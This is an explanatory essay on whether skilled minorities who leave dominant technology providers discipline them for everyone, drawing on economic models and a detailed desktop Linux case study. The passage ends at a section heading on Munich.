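# Technically skilled minorities as a check on dominant technology providers, from desktop Linux to local AI

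## How customers who leave can restrain a dominant provider

Most people who use a computer, email or an AI chatbot rely on one of a few large companies to provide it. A minority do without them. Some run Linux, a free operating system that anyone may copy and change, instead of Microsoft Windows. Others encrypt their mail with the program PGP so that no mail company can read it, or run their own mail server instead of using Google's Gmail. Some now download an AI model and run it on their own machine instead of sending their questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The software costs little or nothing, but using it takes skill that most people lack and have little wish to acquire.

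Supporters of software such as desktop Linux and local AI often claim that it benefits even people who never use it, because a company whose customers can leave has to treat all of them better. The claim is plausible, and economists have worked on versions of it for half a century. A dominant provider is a firm that most users of a technology depend on and that can set prices or terms without losing most of them. Exit means leaving the provider for an alternative. Discipline means a change in price, quality or terms for the customers who stay, made because others left or could leave. A person who moves to Linux and stops paying for Windows benefits from the move, but discipline occurs only if Microsoft then charges some remaining Windows users less or treats them better.

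### Four routes to discipline

A provider that loses customers, or expects to, may lower its price or improve its product to keep the rest. Economists attribute this pressure mainly to marginal customers, those who would leave if the price rose or the quality fell slightly. Even an excellent programmer has no influence on the price of Windows if he would not use it at any price.

Large buyers can also restrain a dominant provider by bargaining. A computer manufacturer or government ministry that buys licences by the hundred thousand can employ a few skilled people to show that an alternative would work, then use that in negotiations. Few of its staff ever need to switch. The weakness of this route is that the gain may go only to the buyer. A ministry keeps its discount, but a manufacturer that competes on price may pass some of its discount on to people who buy its machines.

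The provider may also copy what the alternative does well, as WhatsApp did when it adopted the encryption developed for the small messenger Signal. This can happen while the alternative has very few users, because the provider only needs to see the feature working. That also makes it hard to tell whether the provider feared losing customers, since engineers copy good ideas either way.

Lastly, the alternative can lead to changes in the law or a technical standard. A working product gives legislators and judges evidence that the dominant firm could do things differently, and the people who built it often sit on standards committees. This route needs skilled people to argue for change as well as leave, and doing one can make the other harder.

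### Exit, voice and the lazy monopoly

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, examines that conflict. It asks how a firm, school or party discovers that its performance has slipped, and how it recovers. Customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can complain, campaign and lobby while still dealing with the organization, which he called voice. Exit is easy where a good substitute exists, and it reduces revenue directly, but managers do not learn from it what went wrong. They can learn that from voice, though it takes customers' time and may get no answer. Hirschman thought a firm did best with a mixture of alert customers, who signal that something is wrong, and inert ones, who keep paying while it recovers.

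How well departures restrain a provider depends partly on who leaves first. Hirschman argued that when quality falls, the first to leave may be the customers who care most about quality, who would also have complained loudest and most effectively. When a price rises, by contrast, the first to leave are usually those who valued the product least. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The shippers who minded bad service most had moved to the roads. Losing their revenue hurt the railway less than one might expect, because public money covered its losses, and it no longer faced their complaints. He made a similar point about state schools whose most demanding parents turn to private ones.

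Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes a "lazy monopoly" as an organisation that has power over most of its customers, has little ambition to improve, and benefits from a little competition because its most demanding customers leave instead of complaining. When only a few customers can leave such an organisation, those who remain can be worse off than if nobody could. The same can happen with software, because the people able to replace Windows or Gmail are also the people who write precise bug reports, notice changes to the privacy terms and explain them to journalists. If these people make up 2% of users and all of them leave, the provider keeps 98% of its users but loses perhaps most of its informed critics.

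Departures ease the pressure on a dominant provider only if it can absorb the lost revenue and the people who leave stop criticising it. Absorbing the loss is easy when few leave, but it is much less certain that they will stop criticising. A parent who has moved a child to another school has little reason to attend meetings at the old one, but a programmer who has left Gmail still writes to people who use it, and can point to a working alternative when criticising it. Hirschman later wrote about East Germany in 1989, where citizens' flight to the West set off protest among those who stayed.

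There is little systematic evidence on customers' complaints to companies. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a formal model in which complaints are part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customer. The model predicts more complaints in concentrated markets, and the paper tests it on travellers' tweets to the major American airlines. If the prediction also holds for software, a dominant provider should expect many complaints, and losing its best complainers would matter. It may not hold, because far fewer people can judge an encryption scheme than a late flight.

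### Can an informed few protect everyone?

Hirschman worried about what the minority takes away when it leaves. A more hopeful argument is that the minority can help other customers while it is still choosing. In *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979), Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde responded to lawyers who wanted the state to step in wherever consumers were badly informed. They argued that the average consumer's ignorance is the wrong thing to measure. In a mass market, it costs a shop too much to find out which customers have compared prices, so it offers everyone the same deal. If enough customers do compare, the shop has to make that deal a good one, and those who never compare get it too.

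Schwartz and Wilde used electric clothes dryers to work out how many buyers must compare shops to keep prices competitive. Suppose a dryer costs the shop $200 in variable costs, the competitive price is $400, with the other $200 just covering fixed costs, and no buyer will pay more than $500. A shop that charges $500 earns $300 on each sale instead of $200, but it sells only to those of its customers who visit no other store. Charging $500 is less profitable if $300 times the share of those customers is less than $200, which happens when more than a third of buyers visit at least two stores. Surveys of the time suggested that 35% or more of the buyers of such goods did. With fewer comparers, the model predicts that a cluster of shops will charge the competitive price and others will charge more. With very few, prices cluster near the $500 that a monopolist would charge.

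That one-third figure depends on the chosen numbers, but it is still a useful corrective to looser claims. Senator Paul Douglas, who led the campaign for the American truth-in-lending law, thought a cost-conscious 10% could police the credit market. A national commission put the share who would need to be aware of interest rates at between a third and a half. Schwartz and Wilde noted that neither gave a reason.

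For contract terms, as opposed to prices, there is almost no informed minority. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. An earlier version of the study (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), covering 66 companies, estimated that a seller would do better to lose every licence reader than to pay for a single favourable term, maintenance and support, and that this would probably hold even if readers were ten or a hundred times as common. Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and freeware, where suspicion was reasonable. These findings don't prove that software licences are unfair, since a company may also worry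 about its reputation, but they make an informed minority an unlikely reason for licences to be fair.

A skilled minority like Linux users is larger than this and far better informed, but it may not do better. Schwartz and Wilde's argument depends on further conditions, all of which hold less well for dominant technology firms. Many shops sell the same dryers, whereas most customers of a dominant provider cannot easily use the alternative. The informed must also want roughly what the uninformed want, which Schwartz and Wilde assumed because they had no evidence against it. A programmer who leaves Windows because she wants to read and alter its source code wants something most users would never notice, so a provider that gave in to her would do little for them.

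Most importantly, the provider must be unable to tell expert customers from the rest. Schwartz and Wilde acknowledged that the protection would otherwise disappear. They thought it safe in shops, where sales are quick and anonymous, but doubtful where sellers get to know buyers, as in a car showroom. They also considered a shop that tries to sort customers it doesn't know by putting good and bad versions of a product on the same shelf at the same price. Experts would pick the good ones, but so would some other buyers by luck, and the shop would run short of good ones and lose its experts unless it kept adding more. Software settings don't give the same protection, because inexpert users leave the defaults in place instead of choosing at random. A provider can therefore offer a private, quiet, uncluttered version of its product to everyone who knows where to look, and lose hardly any revenue.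 An online service where every customer has an account can also get to know its customers, which makes it more like the car showroom than the shop.

### When the unskilled pay for the skilled

In some markets, informed customers don't protect uninformed ones and even benefit partly at their expense. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) starts with products that have a low headline price and expensive extras. Over a home printer's life, ink could cost ten times as much as the printer, and in one survey only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

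Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel whose rooms cost it $100 each to supply. Guests who do not think ahead spend $20 on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost the hotel nothing to provide, so competition pushes the advertised price of a room down to $80. Suppose an honest rival charges $100 with free extras and pays to tell everyone about its competitor's hidden charges. A guest who learns this can book the $80 room, bring a mobile phone and avoid the extras, at an inconvenience worth $10. Her total is $90, less than the rival's $100, so she stays with the competitor. The honest hotel has paid to make its competitor's guests better off without winning any of them. They call this the curse of debiasing. It leaves no firm with a reason to educate the public, even when advertising is free and there are many competitors.

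In this account, the knowledgeable customer stays with the provider and avoids the charges, and her price is low because other customers pay them. Someone who uses an ad blocker on an ad-funded website is in a similar position. A skilled minority of this kind does not object to the provider's business model and has some interest in its continuing.

*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) compares the two cases. A search externality exists when everyone does better as the share of savvy consumers grows, and a ripoff externality exists when everyone does better as it shrinks. Small changes in a model's assumptions can turn one into the other, so theory alone cannot settle which one a given market has. In the standard model with a search externality, several sellers offer an identical product, savvy buyers take the cheapest, and the others choose a seller at random. Total profit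 then equals the monopoly profit multiplied by the share of buyers who are not savvy, so if 5% are savvy, profit falls by 5%. This model has no threshold like the one Schwartz and Wilde found, but a small savvy minority has a small effect and gets a disproportionate part of the benefit. Adding sellers makes the split more unequal, because each seller has less chance of winning the savvy buyers and relies more on the others, who end up paying more.

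Armstrong also examined what happens when people can choose whether to become savvy. Too few do, because some of the benefit goes to people who made no effort. A rule that protects those people can also remove the reason to become savvy. In his numerical example, buyers value a product at 1, it costs nothing to make, and learning both sellers' prices costs 0.05. About 95% of buyers choose to learn the prices, and buyers spend about 0.1 on average. A legal price cap of 0.25, meant to help the unlucky few who pay much more, makes learning the prices no longer worthwhile. Nobody does so, and both sellers charge the full 0.25. The example is extreme, but it suggests that a law meant to extend the protection a skilled minority provides could weaken it instead.

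### How usable must the alternative be?

None of these models quite fits a single dominant firm facing a free product that is hard to use, but a simple calculation does. Suppose every user values the incumbent's product at v = 10 and the free alternative at a = 8. The switching cost, meaning the money, time, learning and lost data needed to change over, rises evenly across the population from 0 for the most skilled person to C for the least skilled. The incumbent charges a price p and spends nothing to serve each customer. Where a service is free, p can stand for what users put up with instead, such as advertising or data collection, provided that the firm gains as much from it as users lose.

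A user whose switching cost is c stays if v − p is at least a − c, in other words if c is at least a − v + p. The share who stay is therefore (C − a + v − p)/C, and the incumbent's revenue per head is

p(C − a + v − p)/C.

This is largest at p = (C + v − a)/2. Nobody pays more than the product is worth to them, so the price can't exceed v.

| Highest switching cost, C | Incumbent's best price | Share of users who leave | Revenue per head |
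|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 20% | 8.00 |
| 20 | 10 | 40% | 6.00 |
| 18 | 10 | 44% | 5.56 |
| 10 | 6 | 40% | 3.60 |
| 4 | 3 | 25% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 2.00 |

With C = 20, the incumbent loses 40% of its users but does not lower its price. A cut from 10 to 9 would bring back the 5% of users whose switching costs lie between 7 and 8. Each would pay 9, which adds 0.45 averaged over all users, but the incumbent would give up 1 on each of the 60% who were staying anyway, a loss of 0.60. With C = 10, the same cut brings back 10% of users and gives up 1 on only 20%, so the incumbent makes it and keeps cutting until the price reaches 6. The incumbent lowers its price only when C is below v + a, which is 18 here.

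The number of customers who leave is thus a poor guide to how well the provider is restrained. The same 40% leave at C = 20 and at C = 10, but those who stay pay 10 in the first case and 6 in the second. At C = 2 nobody leaves, yet the price is the lowest in the table, because the alternative is so easy that the threat of leaving is enough to keep it down.

Instead of this even spread, a market with a technically skilled minority may be sharply divided, with a few people who can switch effortlessly and everyone else unable to switch at all. The incumbent can then charge 10 and lose the skilled customers, or charge 2 and keep them. Charging 2 brings in 2 from every customer, while charging 10 brings in 10 from each unskilled customer, so the incumbent will cut its price only if more than 80% of customers are skilled. A skilled minority therefore exerts no pressure through lost sales if nobody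 else can switch, however enthusiastic it is. The pressure comes from people in the middle, who could manage the alternative with some effort, and it grows when somebody makes the alternative easier for them.

### Discounts for those who might leave

The argument so far has assumed that the incumbent must charge everyone the same price. With price discrimination, which means charging different customers different prices, it can offer discounts only to those who might leave. Student licences work this way, as do offers that appear only after a customer clicks "cancel".

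When C = 10, the incumbent would charge 6 if it had to set a single price. If it can recognise the 80% of users whose switching cost is below 8, who would leave at the full price of 10, its best offer to them is 5. Some still leave, but its revenue rises from 3.60 to 4.50 per user. The other 20%, the least skilled, now pay 10 instead of 6, because the firm can separate them from people who might leave. When C = 20, the single price is already 10, so targeting gives the likely leavers a discount and leaves the others' price unchanged.

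If the firm knew each person's switching cost exactly, it could charge everyone who might leave 2 + c, which is just enough to make leaving pointless. Nobody would leave, revenue would reach 6.80 per customer, and those who might have left would be exactly as well off as if they had moved to the alternative. A cheaper deal for developers or large accounts may therefore be a real response to competition without being discipline in the sense defined above, which depends on what the ordinary customer pays.

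### When an alternative needs company

The calculation left out network effects, which matter greatly for messaging and email. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Linux is useful to someone whose friends all run Windows, but a messenger is useless to someone if none of their friends use it.

Suppose a messenger is worth 10 times the share of your contacts who are on it, and a rival that is 50% better is worth 15 times that share. While all your contacts use the old messenger, it is worth 10 to you and the rival is worth 0. Once a share x have moved, the old messenger is worth 10(1 − x) and the rival 15x. These are equal at x = 0.4, so the rival is the better choice only after 40% of your contacts have moved, and anyone who moves earlier is worse off. A rival three times as good as the old messenger would still need 25% of your contacts.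 To be worth choosing when only 5% have moved, it would have to be 19 times as good.

People can soften this by using both messengers. If your contacts keep the old one when they join the new one, you can still reach all of them as before, and you can use the better app with the share x who have joined it. Adding the new messenger then gains you 5x, minus the nuisance of a second app. Before subtracting that nuisance, the gain is only 0.5 when a tenth of your contacts have joined, but it is positive from the first contact, whereas switching completely was a loss until 40% had joined.

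The adoption rate that counts is the one among a person's own contacts, which can differ greatly from the rate in the whole population. More than 40% of a circle of security researchers who write mostly to one another can use a program that 99% of the public has never heard of, and their network may last for decades. The provider's other customers hardly know any of them and so aren't tempted to follow, which leaves the provider with little to fear from lost sales. If such a group changes anything for the majority, it will most likely do so through copying or through law.

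### Five questions for each case

These considerations decide what one needs to know about any alternative before crediting it with an effect on the provider.

1. How many people used it? The figure needs a denominator, which is the provider's whole body of customers, and one large buyer may outweigh many individuals.
2. What did it cost them to use? The fee is usually the smallest part of this. Learning, lost files, missing applications and the hours of upkeep count too, and so does how steeply they rise from the expert to the ordinary user.
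3. Did its value depend on others using it? If it did, a small group could thrive on its own without tempting anyone else to follow.
4. What did the provider do? The answer has to concern the customers who stayed, with special deals for likely leavers counted apart.
5. Did the alternative cause it? A provider may cut a price because its costs fell, because a large commercial rival appeared or because a regulator was asking questions. The timing helps to tell these apart, as do internal documents where a court has brought them to light, and a comparison with markets where the same provider faced no such alternative.

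## Desktop Linux and home computer users

Linux is an operating system, the software that controls a computer's hardware and runs its applications. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, released the first version of its core in 1991, and thousands of programmers have extended it since. Companies soon adopted it for servers, the machines that run websites and office networks, but most home users did not. In 1999 Linux had between ten and fifteen million users, most of whom ran it on servers, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* in *United States v. Microsoft*, the antitrust case that the federal government and a group of states began in 1998.

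Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who wrote the findings, had Microsoft's internal documents and testimony from its customers, so his account of why people stayed with Windows rests on better evidence than most. In 2001 an appeals court overturned his order to break up the company but upheld his conclusion that it had a monopoly in PC operating systems.

### Why most people kept Windows

Most home users use the operating system that comes with their computer. Microsoft sold most copies of Windows to computer manufacturers, which installed it before selling the machines. Judge Jackson found that Microsoft charged manufacturers more unless they drastically limited the number of PCs they sold without an operating system, and that all the major manufacturers agreed to this limit in 1998. The limit made it harder to buy a PC without an operating system and install a pirated copy of Windows. It also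 meant that most people who wanted Linux had to buy Windows first.

PC manufacturers could hardly refuse to include Windows. In 1995 IBM was promoting its own operating system, OS/2, yet it calculated that it would lose 70% to 90% of its PC sales if it left out Windows 95. By 1999 a few manufacturers planned to offer Linux on some machines, but none planned to replace Windows with it on an appreciable number of PCs.

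Someone who installed Linux anyway then ran into what Jackson called the applications barrier to entry. A program is expensive to write and almost free to copy, so developers write first for the system with the most users, and adapting the program to a second system costs more. Users want the system with the most programs, including ones they don't need yet but may want later. Each developer would gain if many others also wrote for a new system, but few want to go first. Some do because the first word processor or photo editor on a new system has no competition there. Once each category has one program, that incentive disappears and growth can stall.

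Windows had more than 70,000 applications at the time and Apple's Mac OS more than 12,000. OS/2 reached about 2,500 applications and a tenth of the market, but IBM stopped courting developers in 1996 after spending tens of millions of dollars. BeOS, a small system for people who worked with sound and video, survived with about 1,000 applications because nearly all its users kept Windows on the same machine. A rival could therefore survive, and even make a profit, without drawing many people away from Windows. Linux had an advantage because its volunteers did not need to sell anything and so could write programs for a small audience. Jackson expected them to produce popular programs such as browsers and office software, but thought there were too few of them to write and maintain everything else.

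The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the figure of 70,000 and published a paper disputing that the barrier existed. Each person uses only a few of the 70,000 programs, but different people need different ones, and one missing program, such as the one a child's school requires, is enough to keep a household on Windows. Linux therefore has an indirect network effect, because its users need enough other people to run it that companies will write software for them.

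Hardware makers had the same reason to neglect Linux. A printer, graphics card or Wi-Fi chip needs a driver, a small program that lets the operating system control it, and manufacturers wrote drivers for Windows because that was what their customers used. Linux programmers often had to work out for themselves how a device behaved. In the 2000s some laptop owners could get online only with NDISwrapper, a tool that loaded their Wi-Fi chip's Windows driver into Linux. Drivers have improved greatly since then, but for years home users had to try Linux to find out whether it would work on their machines.

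Linux also comes in many versions, known as distributions, which different groups assemble from the same core with different desktops, update schedules and ways of installing software. Experts can pick the one they like, but beginners don't know how to choose, and software companies have to decide which versions to test and support. Even on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, no version dominates. GaugeDB's *Is Linux growing on Steam?* (2026) reports that the most common one ran on 22% of Linux computers in November 2026, the next on 16% and the third on 8%.

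### How many people use it

StatCounter, a web analytics company, publishes the most widely quoted figures for desktop Linux's share. It counts page views on more than a million websites, so a person who reads a hundred pages counts a hundred times. Galov's *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share* gives StatCounter's 2019 figure for Linux as roughly 1.6%. ITPro's *Linux just hit an all-time high share of the global desktop market* reports that the share passed 4% for the first time in early 2024, partly because of growth in India.

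In 2026 the series became erratic. Pomeyrol (2026), in *Linux vuelve a superar el 6% de cuota en PC según StatCounter*, reported 3.81% in May, 8.76% in August, 4.54% in September and 6.12% in the latest figure. Millions of people can't have installed Linux over one summer and removed it by the autumn. Galov blames traffic that StatCounter briefly misclassified as "Unknown", while Windows Latest (2026) blames AI agents and other bots, many of which browse the web from Linux machines. Bots do distort such counts. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, tries to separate people from bots, and Linux's share of its North American traffic was about 16% with automated traffic included and 4.7% without it. Pomeyrol regarded the cause of StatCounter's swings as unsettled.

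Valve, the company that owns Steam, avoids this problem by surveying its customers' computers each month. Participation is voluntary, and the survey covers only people who play PC games, a use that long favoured Windows. The results also depend on who answers. In October 2017, users of simplified Chinese rose from 30% to 56% of the sample, and the Linux share fell from 0.60% to 0.32%. Annual averages are more reliable than single months. Linux averaged 1.13% in 2014, 0.56% in 2018 and 3.84% in the first eleven months of 2026. A fair estimate of its share of home computers in late 2026 is 4% to 6%.

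Linux's share is far higher among programmers. Galov cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for developers, in which 16.7% of respondents used Linux itself for work and 16.8% used the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a Microsoft feature that runs Linux programs inside Windows. Respondents could give more than one answer, so the two groups may overlap.

### Proton and the Steam Deck

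Jackson had considered whether a rival could get around the applications barrier by reproducing the thousands of interfaces through which programs call on Windows, so that those programs would run unaltered on the rival system. He thought this "virtually impossible" because Microsoft kept adding interfaces and IBM had already tried and failed at great expense. Volunteers had been attempting it on Linux since 1993 in a project called Wine, with mixed results.

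In August 2018 Valve released Proton, which combines Wine with software that converts Windows graphics commands into a form that Linux can use. Steam runs Proton in the background, so players can install Windows games as if they were Linux games. Valve was building on 25 years of work on Wine, and it only needed games to work. It also had a commercial motive, because it depended on Windows and wanted an alternative. In 2012 Microsoft had put its own app shop into Windows 8, and Valve's head, Gabe Newell, called that version a catastrophe for the PC business.

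Valve's earlier Linux computers for the living room, the Steam Machines of 2015, failed because developers had to adapt each game and few did. The Steam Deck, a handheld computer that went on sale in February 2022, runs Windows games through Proton. It also removed the other barriers to gaming on Linux, since it came with one version of the system, SteamOS, already installed on hardware whose drivers Valve had checked.

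GaugeDB publishes Linux's average share in Valve's survey for each year and the share of Linux computers that run SteamOS. Multiplying the two separates people who play on the Steam Deck and similar machines from everyone else who plays on Linux.

| Year | Linux, share of all Steam computers | SteamOS | Other versions of Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.56% | – | 0.56% |
| 2021 | 0.97% | – | 0.97% |
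| 2022 | 1.20% | 0.19% | 1.01% |
| 2023 | 1.53% | 0.53% | 1.00% |
| 2024 | 1.95% | 0.79% | 1.16% |
| 2025 | 2.62% | 0.79% | 1.83% |
| 2026 (to November) | 3.84% | 0.86% | 2.98% |

From 2022 to 2024 nearly all the growth came from SteamOS, and therefore from people who had bought a device and may not have cared which operating system it ran. After 2024 SteamOS barely grew, while the share of other versions of Linux more than doubled. Most computers running those versions probably came with Windows, which their owners replaced. Proton matters to these owners too, because it lets them keep their games. GamingOnLinux (2025), a site sympathetic to Linux, attributed the growth to SteamOS, Proton and annoyance at the AI features Microsoft was adding to Windows.

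These players no longer lose much performance by using Linux. In June 2025, the technology site Ars Technica tested recent games on a Lenovo handheld and found that they generally ran faster on SteamOS than on Windows 11, according to a summary on the mailing list of WLUG, a Linux user group in New Zealand. Some popular online games still don't run on Linux because their makers rely on anti-cheating software built for Windows. Electronic Arts withdrew its shooter *Apex Legends* from Linux players in October 2024, saying that cheats were too hard to detect there. Even when a game can run well on Linux, its developer can still decide that supporting a small group of players isn't worth the effort.

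### When free support for Windows 10 ended

Microsoft stopped providing free security updates for Windows 10 by default on 14 October 2025, according to Trebilcock and Morgan's *Windows 10 is now ending security support in October 2027*, written for the British consumer organisation Which?. Windows 11 does not officially support most PCs made before about 2018. Owners of those machines could buy a new one, enrol in a temporary scheme for further updates, carry on without them or install Linux. Linux supporters had hoped for such an opportunity for years.

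Most people moved to Windows 11. In November 2025, a month after the deadline, Windows 10 ran on 29.06% of all Steam computers and Windows 11 on 65.59%, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 Climbs a New High on Steam*. The November 2026 figures in 2game.info's *Steamの11月の調査でLinuxが4.18% SteamOSは約2.8倍に* (2026) are shares of Windows computers only. Converted to shares of all Steam computers, they are about 20.3% for Windows 10 and 73.2% for Windows 11. Over the year, Windows 10 lost 8.8 points, Windows 11 gained 7.6 and Linux gained 1.0, from 3.20% to 4.18%. The survey doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show which system each user switched to. If every new Linux computer had come from Windows 10, about one in nine departures from Windows 10 would have been to Linux.

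Many people stayed on Windows 10. Its share of Windows machines on StatCounter fell from around 45% in late 2025 to 26.27% some five months after the deadline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction, nears 75% market share*. The decline then stopped, and the share was 27.83% in September 2026. That was about 21% of all desktop computers, more than four times Linux's share on the same measure. *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer* (Okemwa, 2026) polled readers of the site Windows Central, and 68% said they would stay on Windows 10 through 2027.

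Microsoft first conceded an extra year of updates to home users who paid about $30, spent 1,000 Microsoft reward points or backed up their settings to OneDrive, its online storage service. In September 2025 it made a second concession by dropping the OneDrive condition, but only in the European Economic Area, where consumer groups had complained that it broke the EU's Digital Markets Act (Holwerda, 2025, *Another win for the Digital Markets Act*). Linux was as easy to install in the United States as in Europe, so the threat of users switching to it can't explain why only Europeans got the better terms.

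In June 2026 Microsoft extended free Windows 10 security updates for everyone enrolled to 12 October 2027. The reason for this decision is less clear. *Microsoft extends Windows 10 extended security updates program amid RAMpocalypse* (Bowden, 2026) and *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* (James, 2026) both report it alongside a shortage of memory chips that was raising the price of new PCs. Fear of Linux may have played some part, since a household that couldn't afford a new PC could install Linux on its old one for free. The timing doesn't favour that explanation, because only three weeks earlier *Linux's market share in Steam drops for a third straight month* (Hales, 2026) had reported that Linux was losing share on Steam while Windows 11 grew.

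### Did home users get a better Windows because of Linux?

The best evidence on price comes from the antitrust trial. Jackson found that Microsoft did not consider the prices of other PC operating systems when it set the price of Windows 98. Two years earlier, the executive in charge of sales to manufacturers had told his colleagues that the main competition was piracy. A Microsoft study of November 1997 found that the company could have charged $49 for the upgrade to Windows 98 but would earn the most at $89, and it charged $89. In the calculation of how usable an alternative must be, Microsoft fits the case of a firm with so many captive customers that it charges its full price and accepts losing a few.

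Microsoft later cut one price by letting people with Windows 7 or 8 move to Windows 10 free for a year from July 2015. Linux then ran on less than 1% of Steam computers and its share was shrinking, so there are better explanations for the cut than competition from Linux. Apple had stopped charging for new versions of its Mac system in 2013, and Microsoft wanted as many people as possible on one version of Windows so that developers would write for it.

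Regulators also got Microsoft to collect less data. In July 2016 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered the company to stop collecting excessive data through Windows 10. The CNIL closed the case a year later, after Microsoft had nearly halved the data it gathered at the lowest collection setting. Linux's share on Steam fell from 0.87% to 0.62% between 2016 and 2017.

Windows account rules and advertising became more intrusive while Linux was growing. Windows 11 Home has required a Microsoft account at set-up since its release in 2021. Skilled users knew commands that bypassed this requirement, but Microsoft began removing those commands from test versions in October 2025. Microsoft also started showing advertisements for apps in the Start menu in April 2024, which users can turn off if they know about the setting.

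Microsoft did respond to Linux where users could easily switch. In 2016 it released the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which lets many programmers use Linux tools without giving up Windows. This concession to users who were likely to leave doesn't help a household that uses its PC for homework and tax returns. In handheld gaming, where a rival device came with Linux installed, Microsoft and Asus released an Xbox-branded device in October 2025 that starts in a full-screen games menu instead of the Windows desktop. One contributor to the WLUG list dismissed it as mainly a branding exercise.

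The strongest candidate for a case in which Linux users' departures improved Windows for everyone is recent. Ars Technica's *The RAMpocalypse has bought Microsoft valuable time in the fight against SteamOS* (2026) noted that Windows ran on about 96% of Steam computers for a decade, then dropped to just over 92%. By August 2026, according to Gizchina's *Linux Didn't Take Over North America* (2026), Microsoft was rushing to fix annoyances in Windows 11 after criticism of the AI it had put throughout the system. If so, Windows users who had never heard of Proton benefited too. But many of the critics still used Windows, and more people held out on Windows 10 than left for Linux. Gamers' departures may have helped, but Microsoft would probably have made the changes without them.

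### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of a new class of laptops that would go on sale on 18 June. Recall saves an image of the screen every few seconds so that users can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default.

Security researchers got hold of Recall before its launch. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, showed that it kept the text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database, where malicious software running under the user's account could copy it. Alexander Hagenah published a small program that copied the data. Britain's data protection regulator said it was making enquiries. On 7 June 2024 Microsoft announced that Recall would be off by default and that users would have to prove their identity to open it. On 13 June it withdrew the feature from the launch. That same day its president, Brad Smith, answered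 questions in Congress about security failures that had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. Testers received a rebuilt version that November, and the general release followed in April 2025, still off by default and with an option to remove it.

Customers leaving can't have caused the change, because nobody outside testing had used Recall yet and the laptops weren't in the shops. Microsoft's announcement of 7 June referred to feedback it had received before any customer had the feature. Fear of losing customers later is harder to rule out. A buyer put off by Recall could have chosen an Apple laptop or an ordinary Windows one, and large firms might have delayed their orders, but Linux wasn't the likely alternative for most of those buyers.

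Microsoft responded to criticism from experts who could easily have left Windows. Beaumont and Hagenah found the flaw in Recall because they were still studying Windows closely, and their work changed the default for people who would never have looked for the setting. Other developers have also used their skills to protect less technical users. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots by default on Windows, which protects its users there whether or not they have heard of Recall.

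## Linux as a bargaining tool for manufacturers, governments and firms

As large buyers, manufacturers and governments had bargaining power that home users mostly lacked, and Microsoft made them offers it never made to households. People who bought the manufacturers' laptops sometimes benefited from those offers.

### Windows XP for small laptops

In late 2007 the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus began selling the Eee PC, a very small laptop meant mainly for browsing and email. It ran Linux and cost £199 in Britain, or about $400, according to Hardwidge (2009), in *96 percent of netbooks use Windows, says Microsoft*. Asus had installed Linux and checked the drivers, so its customers avoided the work that kept most home users away from Linux. Other companies brought out similar machines, which the trade called netbooks.

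Windows Vista, then Microsoft's current system, ran badly on such slow hardware, and one press estimate put its price to manufacturers at $73, nearly a fifth of the retail price of an Eee PC. Microsoft had planned to stop selling the older Windows XP to large manufacturers in June 2008, but that April it exempted small, cheap laptops and kept selling XP for them until October 2010. It also charged much less. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Makes $15 Per Windows XP Netbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Microsoft took in under $15 for each machine, and another estimate was $25.

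In *Microsoft, FUD and the netbook market*, Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, credited the Eee PC with Microsoft's repeated extensions of Windows XP sales. Canonical had an interest in that conclusion, but the terms of Microsoft's low-price XP offer support it. Microsoft limited the screen size, memory and disk size of the machines that qualified, so the low price applied to almost exactly the kinds of machine that were selling with Linux. Larger laptops, which hardly any shop sold with Linux, did not qualify.

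The offer worked quickly. Windows went from under 10% of American netbook sales in the first half of 2008 to 96% in February 2009, according to Microsoft's *Windows on netbook PCs a year in review* (2009). The 96% covers only American retailers. Microsoft also cited statements by Canonical and the manufacturer MSI that customers returned Linux netbooks about four times as often as Windows ones. Silicon UK, a technology news site, objected that neither company was a major seller, whereas Acer and Asus together had nearly 60% of the world market. Still, price can't have been the only reason for the shift, because many buyers had expected a small Windows laptop and found that their usual programs didn't run.

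Microsoft won most of the netbook market but earned less on each machine. Its revenue from Windows on PCs fell 8% in the last quarter of 2008, which it blamed on weak PC sales and the shift to netbooks. Slashdot's *Microsoft Boasts 96% Netbook Penetration* asks how the company could gain so much of a market while its sales fell. Replacing a $73 licence with a $15 one would explain this. Linux Pro Magazine's *Microsoft Loses $435 Million in Netbooks* treats the difference as a loss, but its readers pointed out that a copy of XP cost Microsoft almost nothing to make, so the company still earned more than it would have from a Linux sale.

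Netbook buyers gained, provided that manufacturers passed on the saving, which is likely in such a competitive trade. Their gain lasted about two and a half years. From late 2009 Microsoft steered manufacturers towards Windows 7 Starter, a restricted edition whose users couldn't change the desktop picture, and demand for netbooks faded after Apple released the iPad in 2010. Other customers may have gained for longer, because Microsoft designed Windows 7 to run on netbooks and it was lighter than Vista on every machine. Linux was only part of the reason, because complaints about Vista on ordinary PCs were also pushing Microsoft to make Windows lighter.

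### Munich leaves and comes back

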